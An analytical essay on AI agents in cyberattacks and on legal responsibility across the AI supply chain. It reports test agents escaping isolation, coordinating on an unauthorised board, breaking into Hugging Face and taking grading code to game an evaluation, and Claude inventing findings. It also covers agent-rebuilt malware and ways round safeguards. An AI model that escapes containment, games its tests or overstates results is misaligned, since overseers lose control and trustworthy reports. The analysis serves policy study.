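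Outsiders can't easily check this account. Anthropic names no victims and publishes no technical traces, such as network addresses or samples of malicious code, that other security teams could search for in their own records. It also has a commercial interest in showing that its agent is capable and its monitoring works. The 80 to 90% figure is an estimate based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, so it measures how active the agent was rather than how useful. Anthropic admits that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. The speed of the requests makes it plausible that the agent did most of the work, but it is less clear how much more the group achieved than a skilled team with the same scanners would have.

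### Misuse of agents in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers later operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, had adopted the campaign's way of working. People still set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole.

In the most extensive case, a Russian-speaking operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic links the operator to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard. The operator copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. When security products detected the operator's malware, agents rebuilt it until it was no longer detected, so each detection gave defenders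 less time than before.

Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. According to Anthropic, the attackers chose the provider, and its customers became victims because their data was there. A user can therefore point an agent at one organisation and harm hundreds of others they have never heard of.

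Less organised attackers used agents too. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, a lone activist attacked European political parties, and a group that included Chinese undergraduates found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes two more cases, both from July 2026. In one, an AI model carried out an entire ransomware attack, in which victims are locked out of their data until they pay. In the other, somebody used an open-source agent framework to break into Thailand's finance ministry.

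The evidence for the Russian operation is better than that for the 2025 campaign. Anthropic names the malware, and Microsoft separately described part of the same method in July. Anthropic also reports that no attacker in these cyber cases used Fable or Mythos, its models with the strongest cyber abilities. This is encouraging but weak evidence that those models' safeguards work, because Fable was publicly available for only about two months of the period and the attackers were doing well enough with older models.

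### What checks on requests and accounts can see

A classifier that examines one request at a time has little evidence of whether the request is part of an attack, because system administrators also scan networks, test passwords and export databases every day. In the 2025 campaign the attackers' software divided the work into tasks like these, and Anthropic says that each looked legitimate in isolation. The evidence of a crime came from the tasks taken together, much as Direct Sales could have discovered what Dr Tate was doing by adding up his morphine orders.

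A combination of requests can be much stronger evidence of an attack than any single request. Suppose that 100 of a host's 100,000 customers are attackers, that each attacker requests the same five kinds of task in a week, and that 20% of honest customers request any given kind. If one of those kinds is a network scan, only about one in 200 customers who ask for a scan is an attacker, so refusing them all would be unreasonable. But if honest customers' requests for each kind are independent of one another, only about 32 honest customers will request all five. About three in four of the customers who request all five are then attackers.

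Security testers weaken this result because their work involves requesting all five kinds of task. If the honest customers include 500 testers, attackers are only 100 of 632, or 16%. If the host verifies 450 of the testers and excludes them from the count, attackers are 100 of the remaining 182, or 55%. Programmes like OpenAI's trusted access for security professionals therefore make suspicious activity by everyone else stronger evidence of an attack, as well as giving honest testers a model that refuses less.

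A host that verifies its customers learns who they are, but not whether the owner of each target has agreed to the test. The German court advised the testing firm to keep records of its clients' permission, and a host could ask for such records before letting an agent attack a live system. Checking them would be slow, but when a test takes an agent hours, the customer can usually wait for the check.

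Account-level monitoring works only if the host keeps enough requests to reconstruct a campaign. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Anthropic keeps queries to Fable for 30 days to detect misuse, which also reduces honest customers' privacy. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse found through automated safeguards and human investigation, a count that excludes any it missed. An analysis of these accounts found that high-risk attackers now stand out more by how they organise agents than by technical skill, which is another reason to examine patterns of activity.

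Attackers can also hide by using somebody else's account. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The host would have seen a legitimate business whose behaviour had suddenly changed. Other customers spread their activity over many accounts. CyberScoop reports that operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training another model. A host therefore has to look for patterns across accounts as well as within them, and even then it sees only its own customers. It sees only part of the activity if an attacker divides the work among several companies' models, and none of it if the attacker runs a model with open weights.

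### Whether makers of hacking agents share responsibility

Some developers make agents specifically for breaking into systems, usually to help security testers. Happe and colleagues, two of whom have built such agents, argue that the agents differ from older tools in three ways. The agents' actions are hard to predict or explain, their possible effects are open-ended, and people with little training can use them. Older tools sometimes had one of these features, but the absence of the other two limited the damage. For example, a scanner can crash a power plant's fragile equipment, but few people can get near enough to run one there.

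Developers also lose a traditional precaution when they don't know the target. A researcher who writes code to exploit one flaw can warn the company responsible and wait for a fix before publishing. The maker of a general hacking agent has no particular company to warn, because the agent will look for flaws in whatever system a user names.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi's theory of distributed moral responsibility is demanding in such cases. As Happe and colleagues summarise it, many people can together cause a serious harm through acts that are each neither good nor evil in themselves. Everyone who contributed causally is then fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, though good reasons can override the default. For the 2025 campaign, the default would cover the developers of the open-source scanners, the designers of the software that connected Claude to those scanners, Anthropic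 and the operators. Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity would exclude anyone on that list who could not reasonably have known about the wrong.

The main objection to holding developers responsible is that they can neither foresee nor prevent most uses. Happe and colleagues imagine a developer who gives a testing agent the best available safeguards against attacking systems outside the agreed list. A user later replaces the agent's model with a more capable one, which gets past those safeguards in a way nobody could have anticipated. Blaming the developer would mean judging their decision by knowledge and powers they didn't have when they made it.

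This is a strong defence against blame but a weaker one against responsibility in the sense of Floridi's 2016 article *Faultless Responsibility*. A developer who did nothing wrong may still be the person best placed to repair the agent. Happe and colleagues accept that such a developer keeps a causal role and perhaps the duties that go with it.

The defence also weakens as models improve. When a new generation of models arrived around November 2025, the success rate of Happe and Cito's testing agent rose 16- to 25-fold. Researchers had often justified publishing such agents by arguing that they did not yet work well enough to be dangerous. A developer who lets users change the model can now expect a large jump in ability, even if nobody can predict which safeguard will fail. Relying on today's weak performance as the safeguard would be careless.

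Requiring a person to approve each important step helps honest testers prevent accidents, but it doesn't stop criminals, who can approve the attack themselves. The espionage operators did this before the agent moved from looking for weaknesses to breaking in.

Defenders need the same abilities as attackers, which is a good reason for makers not to stop building these tools altogether. Mozilla reported 423 security fixes in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, and credited Anthropic's Mythos Preview with 271 of the fixes in a single release. Happe and colleagues still expect attackers to gain more in the short term, because defenders have to repair each flaw and many are already overstretched. They generally favour open weights, which defenders can inspect and run themselves, but recommend that developers of models with strong hacking abilities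 keep the weights closed and check who their customers are. That seems right for the most capable models, provided the checks are quick enough for a defender in an emergency.

### The break-in at Hugging Face and California's lawsuit

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked a target that no user had named. OpenAI was testing how well they could hack, using exercises on systems it had set up for this. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Happe and colleagues describe this as cheating, because the agents targeted the systems behind the exercise to get the solution instead of working it out.

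METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test rather than stealing the answers. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), on 19 July five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

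Happe and colleagues report that Anthropic's agents also escaped a test environment and broke into outside services the same month. They cite a Politico article for the figure of three affected organisations.

Hugging Face's staff then wanted to use Anthropic's Opus model to investigate the attack, but its cyber safeguards blocked the work, so they switched to an open-weight model. A verified-access scheme could have prevented this, but Hugging Face would have needed approval beforehand, because an organisation that has just discovered a break-in can't wait days for it.

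Hacking laws fit this incident poorly. The Budapest Convention covers only intentional break-ins, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended this one. But OpenAI can't blame a customer, as most developers in its position would, because it made the agents, ran them on its own systems and set their goal. Like NSO, it has to answer for what its own system did to somebody else's computers, although NSO meant to use WhatsApp's servers and OpenAI did not plan to use Hugging Face's.

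California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on that claim.

If foreseeability decides the case, California doesn't have to show that OpenAI could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face, just as the port scanner's developer need not have heard of the clinic. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, which suggests it knew they might reach outside systems. It could answer that nobody expected hundreds of agents to organise themselves, and that its precautions were reasonable by the standards of the time. That answer would be weaker for this test than for an ordinary product, because OpenAI was running the test to find out how well the agents could break into systems and so had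 little basis for assuming they couldn't escape isolation.

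## Duties when releasing model weights and agent frameworks

OpenAI had no customer to blame for the break-in at Hugging Face, but responsibility is harder to assign when one group publishes a model, another publishes an agent framework, a third sells a product built from both, and a customer supplies the target.

Suppose company A trains a general-purpose language model and publishes the weights. A group of volunteers, B, publishes an agent framework that lets any model search the web, fill in forms and remember what it has found. Company C combines the two in a recruitment assistant that ranks job applicants after reading what they have posted online. C runs the assistant on its own servers and sells it to employers. One customer types in the name of a former partner who has moved away to escape him. The assistant finds her new workplace, and he attacks her there.

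The customer is primarily responsible. C received the woman's name and could have refused the search, but A and B never saw the request and had never heard of C. They might also have missed the danger in testing, because A's model can't search the web alone and B's framework can't work out which of 40 women with the same name is the right one. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that some risks arise when different suppliers' technologies interact and may not appear until somebody uses the finished system.

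### What the AI Act requires of model providers

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for finished AI systems. A's model comes under the first set, which has applied since 2 August 2025, according to a timeline from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Article 53 requires A to:

- keep technical documentation on training and testing, and give it to regulators on request;
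- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law; and
- publish a summary of the training data.

A is exempt from the first two duties if it publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, together with information about the model's design and use. None of the four duties requires A to consider what users might do to other people.

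Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and publishing the weights does not exempt the provider. The provider must test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, though this last duty has little effect once anyone can download the weights.

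Wang and colleagues criticise thresholds of this kind. Regulators like these thresholds because computing power is easy to measure, but it is often a poor guide to the harm a model might cause in a particular use. A model far below the threshold could have helped C's customer find his victim.

In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how providers can meet these duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act pays relatively little attention to malicious use of agents, while the code calls for extensive measures against it. For models with systemic risk, the code calls for safeguards that withstand attempts to remove them by further training, taking into account how the provider releases the model. This standard is hard to meet for models with open weights. But the code concentrates on four large-scale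 risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), none of which covers helping a man find a particular woman.

Signing the code doesn't guarantee that a provider complies with the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", although providers may rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate.

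C could also become a model provider if it retrained A's model heavily. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Adapting a model to recruitment would normally take far less.

The amendments postponed several duties. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* and AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator, give most of the dates that now matter to this supply chain:

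- From 2 August 2026, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.
- From 2 December 2026, new bans apply to AI systems that undress people or produce child sexual abuse material.
- From 2 December 2027, the main duties apply to high-risk systems in listed areas such as employment.
- From 2 August 2028, they apply to high-risk systems that are part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

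### Suppliers of components for high-risk systems

C's assistant is high-risk because employers use it to select applicants. From December 2027 C will have to manage its risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Under Article 25, the companies that supply C must agree with it in writing what information, technical access and other help it needs in order to comply. The article exempts people who publish tools and components under a free and open-source licence, so B doesn't have this duty. But the exemption expressly excludes general-purpose models, so it doesn't cover A.

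This rule seems hard to apply because C may have downloaded the weights without telling A, and a popular model has thousands of users like C. A could perhaps put standard terms in its licence. The rule also fits badly with Article 53, which exempts open-source providers from preparing much of the information that C would ask for.

Suppose instead that C sold a general research assistant and one of its customers turned it into a recruitment tool. The customer would become the provider of a high-risk system, and C would have to help by disclosing the assistant's known limitations and the ways it fails. C can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its assistant into a high-risk system. That is fair if C means it, but such a sentence is easy to add to the terms of use and won't stop many customers.

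The EU AI Act contains few rules for developers of agent frameworks. It generally exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency rules, and a framework supplied without a model may not count as an AI system. Yet these developers make choices that affect safety, such as whether agents ask for approval before they act and whether they keep a log.

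Different authorities would also supervise different parts of the chain. The European Commission's AI Office is responsible for A's model. It also supervises most systems that companies build on their own models, but C built its assistant on someone else's model, so a national authority would normally supervise C. An investigator trying to determine whether the fault lay in the model or the product would need both authorities.

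### Foreseeable misuse

C must prepare for some uses it never intended. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. C couldn't have foreseen this customer or this victim, but it could easily have foreseen that some customers would look up people who had never applied for a job. It could have limited the assistant to searching for people with an application on file.

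*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide, recommends that developers identify foreseeable misuse before release. It also suggests that each organisation take on the tasks for which it has enough information or ability to act usefully, or substantially more than others in the chain. A can test whether its model is unusually good at identifying people from scattered clues. B can make agents ask before they contact or look up a private person. Only C can sensibly run checks specific to the application, because it knows what its product is for.

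The EU's new ban on undressing tools, which was still being negotiated when the Amsterdam court ruled against xAI in March, makes foreseeable misuse part of the definition of an offence. The final version prohibits putting an AI system on the market if its intended purpose is to make such images. It also prohibits marketing a system if its design makes them a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The ban therefore extends beyond dedicated apps to general image editors with weak filters, but allows editors with good ones.

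The ban applies to systems, and under the Act a model becomes a system only when someone adds components such as a user interface. The ban probably doesn't cover a developer that publishes an image model as bare weights, but it does cover a company that turns those weights into an app. If the developer also supplies a simple interface, it probably has to comply. The amending regulation lists safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and detecting abuse. The first two are more useful for published software, because a user can delete a separate filter in minutes, and deleting it hardly seems to be a significant technical modification.

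AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), written before the final text, argued that providers who take appropriate precautions shouldn't be liable when others misuse their systems or break the safeguards. Legislators largely accepted this, but providers must still account for foreseeable ways around their safeguards. When someone reports a new workaround, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system. An open-source developer might do this by publishing a repaired version, which a host would have to install.

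### The American rule on component parts

The woman might want damages as well as a fine. Under the American component-parts rule, a supplier is liable for harm from someone else's finished product in two situations: a defect in the component caused the harm, or the supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component and the integration created a defect in the product that caused the harm.

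In the 1990s, patients whose jaw implants had broken down sued DuPont, which had sold the implant maker the Teflon used in them. Courts generally ruled for DuPont because Teflon was a sound material with many uses and DuPont hadn't designed the implants. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida applied the second consideration, the supplier's role in the finished product, to AI. A mother had sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death. The judge let the claim against Google continue because she had plausibly alleged that Google helped integrate its models into the chatbot app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

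If C only downloaded the weights, A's position is much like DuPont's. If A's engineers spent a month helping C make the assistant better at finding people, A's role would be closer to the one the mother alleged Google had played. This gives A a reason to avoid helping C, although those engineers might have noticed that C wasn't checking names against applications.

A's model might also be defective in itself. The woman's lawyers could argue that A should have trained it to refuse to locate people in hiding. A would reply that the same ability helps journalists check sources and families find missing relatives, and that C was better placed to add a limit suited to recruitment. A's argument is stronger, unless the model helped even when a user made a violent purpose obvious. American courts also disagree about when software counts as a product.

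### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which extends strict liability to defective software, applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The directive also covers psychological harm, as Inside Privacy explains. Its recitals, reproduced by Lexaris, treat software that customers use over the internet as a product, so C's hosted assistant is a product.

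The woman would still have to prove that the assistant was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect given its foreseeable use. C would say that it worked as designed. She could answer that nobody expects a recruitment tool to track down people who haven't applied for a job. If she proved that a defect helped to cause her injury, the directive wouldn't allow C to reduce its liability on the ground that a third party, here the attacker, also contributed.

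B isn't liable under the directive, which doesn't cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a bug in B's framework caused the harm, C would be liable as the manufacturer that put the framework in a commercial product. This division is sensible because C can test the framework before selling anything and can buy insurance, while volunteers who faced such claims might stop publishing.

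The directive also covers manufacturers of defective components, including intangible ones, according to IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* (2024). It is less clear whether A is such a manufacturer. Giving the weights away doesn't necessarily make the release non-commercial, since A may publish them to attract customers to its paid services. Supplying software in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial, according to the chart. But the recitals treat "mere source code" as information, not a product, and A could argue that a file of numbers is similar. That argument seems weak, because a computer can run the weights to produce answers, much as it runs finished software. The recitals name providers of AI *systems* as manufacturers but don't settle whether someone who publishes only a model is one.

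According to heise online's *Manufacturers of software and AI soon be liable for their products*, a manufacturer remains in control and can be liable for errors that appear later as long as it can provide updates. C can fix its assistant for every customer overnight, but A can only publish a corrected model and can't make C install it.

Each member state must write the rules into its own law by 9 December. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that only about a third had published draft laws. In a country that misses the deadline, the woman might have to rely on older rules, because a directive alone doesn't impose duties on private companies.

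### The claim against Stability AI

An American court may soon have to decide what a publisher of model weights owes to people harmed by apps that others build on those weights. On 14 July 2026, plaintiffs already suing xAI over Grok added Stability AI, which publishes the image model Stable Diffusion, to their lawsuit. The five plaintiffs say people used the companies' models to turn photographs of them as minors into sexual abuse material. Their claims include negligence, defective design and public nuisance (Michigan Public, 2026).

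Lieff Cabraser, one of the firms representing the plaintiffs, proposes a nationwide class of people whose childhood photographs someone altered with apps built on Stability's models. The firm alleges that Stability trained early versions on a dataset known to contain abuse material. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports further allegations that version 1.0 had a filter, but other developers could make modified versions without it. Stability allegedly strengthened the protections in version 2.0, then weakened them after users complained that the restrictions were "prude". The company didn't respond to CyberScoop's request for comment, and the allegations remain unproven.

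Stability can argue that it never saw a photograph or a request, and that other companies built and sold the apps. The plaintiffs answer that the model was dangerous when Stability released it. If they can show this, the component-parts rule gives Stability little protection, because a supplier is liable for its own defective part even if it didn't help build the app.

The history of version 2.0 may be the plaintiffs' best evidence. A developer can often argue that a safeguard was impractical or that nobody had thought of it, but Stability would find this difficult if it had already released a version with the safeguard and then removed the safeguard to please users. It might answer that the stricter version was worse at drawing ordinary people, which would harm honest users. A jury would have to weigh that harm against the abuse. But worse pictures of adults wouldn't explain a failure to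 remove child abuse images from the training data.

Plaintiffs also have difficulty proving their case, because a victim of an undressing app may not know which model the app used or how much the app's developer had changed it.

### Statutes in California and New York

American states have mostly required developers of the largest models to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, whether they host it or publish the weights. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, so an attack on one person falls far below the threshold. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually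 within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

SB 53 also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. If B's framework crashed a thousand hospital computers because of an ordinary bug, A wouldn't be responsible just because its model was running at the time.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul, it largely follows SB 53, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that version, a developer would have been responsible for harm inflicted by another person only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the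 other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm. These conditions are stricter than ordinary foreseeability, because a consequence can be foreseeable without being probable. They would protect a careful publisher of weights but not one that ignored an obvious safeguard against a likely use.

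Federal guidance is voluntary. In January 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It advises developers to predict how people might misuse a model, measure its dangerous abilities and decide before release whether their safeguards are good enough. The draft also advises other companies in the supply chain.

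The table shows whom the main rules would reach if A publishes weights, B publishes a framework without charge, and C sells a product.

| Rule | A (weights) | B (framework) | C (product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: duties for general-purpose models | Yes, but fewer if the licence is open and there is no systemic risk | No | Only after heavy retraining |
| AI Act: written agreements for high-risk systems | Yes | No | Yes |
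| AI Act: ban on undressing tools | Probably not for bare weights | Probably not | Yes, if the product can make such images |
| American component-parts rule | If the model is defective or A helped to integrate it | If the framework is defective or B helped to integrate it | Liable under the rules for finished products |
| EU product liability directive | Uncertain | No | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | If the model is large enough | No | Normally no |

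Volunteers who release an agent framework have almost no duties, which is reasonable. But a company might give away the same framework to win customers for its paid model. Such a company can afford to test what agents do with the framework, yet the AI Act's exemption for open-source components depends mainly on the licence, not on who publishes them.

### The argument over open weights

Some critics think a developer should never publish the weights of a highly capable model, because after release it could not refuse a stalker's request or recall the copies. The developers of Tornado Cash similarly gave up control of its pools.

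Supporters of open release reply that outside researchers can study published weights far more closely than a hosted service, and that smaller companies can compete without a large developer's permission. Security teams benefit too, as Hugging Face's staff did when they investigated the break-in.

Supporters also argue that only the *added* risk should count. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set this out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), asking what an attacker could already do with search engines, existing software or closed models, how well existing defences work, and how much more harm the open model makes possible. If a stalker can find his victim as quickly with an ordinary people-search website, A's model adds little to the danger.

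OpenAI tested for added risk before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and colleagues retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. It was slightly better than other open models at some biological tasks, but not by enough to add much risk. This was the right kind of test, because it measured what a determined user could train the model to do as well as how the model behaved on release. But OpenAI ran the test on a model it wanted to publish, and by late 2026 the result is weak evidence about newer models.

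Safeguards at release vary widely. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Agents based on it were 12 times as likely as those based on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. The American models included gpt-oss, which has open weights, so open weights don't have to come with weak refusals. But refusals won't last long if users can remove them by retraining the model.

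Filtering dangerous material out of the training data may last longer. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), did this with material related to biological weapons for fairly small models. The filtering caused no measured loss of other abilities, and the models resisted retraining on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of the removed kind of material. But they could still use dangerous information given to them. An agent framework with a search tool gives a model such information, so B can partly undo A's precaution without meaning to.

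Anthropic's tests after the June 2026 export order support the argument about added risk, but they are not reassuring. Kimi K2.7, which matched Fable's demonstration of a software attack, comes from a series of models with published weights. This suggests that existing open models are already quite capable, so comparing new releases with them becomes a more lenient test each time. If every new open model made attackers 5% more successful than the last, 14 releases would nearly double their success (1.05¹⁴ ≈ 1.98), even though no single developer had added much.

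A developer should therefore compare a new model with a fixed baseline as well as with its latest rivals. For most models, the benefits of publishing the weights probably outweigh the added risk. If a model would give many people a serious new ability to attack others, A should keep the weights private until defences have improved. Barrett and colleagues recommend staged release, among other controls. A could first offer the model through hosted access, watch how people misuse it, and use what it learns to decide whether to publish the weights.

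### A survey of 272 experts

Many specialists think responsibility should start near the top of the supply chain. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. Between September and November 2025, 214 people completed all three rounds.

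The experts rated how responsible seven groups were for addressing each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose AI received a median of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. One participant compared model developers to social media platforms, calling them "the best point of intervention". Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received a median of 4 or 5 for most risks, and deployers such as C were given moderate to high responsibility for many. Members of the public affected by AI, such as the woman in the example, usually received 2 or 3 for responsibility but 4 or 5 for vulnerability. Saeri and colleagues warn that when too many parties share responsibility, none of them may act on it.

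The panel isn't representative. Some participants nominated themselves, 79% came from Europe or North America, and people rated only risks they said they knew about, which may have favoured the most worried. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues also point out that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, so more data wouldn't settle it.

The survey's definition of responsibility is a bigger limitation for published weights, because it combined three things in one rating: an obligation to act, the ability to act, and a causal contribution to the harm. These usually occur together for the host of a closed model. Once A has published its weights, it has still contributed to whatever people do with them, but it has lost most of its ability to prevent harm. The survey had no separate questions about open and closed developers, or about who should be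 legally liable. A rating of 5 therefore doesn't show whether the experts thought A should pay for later harm or only that it should have taken more care before release.
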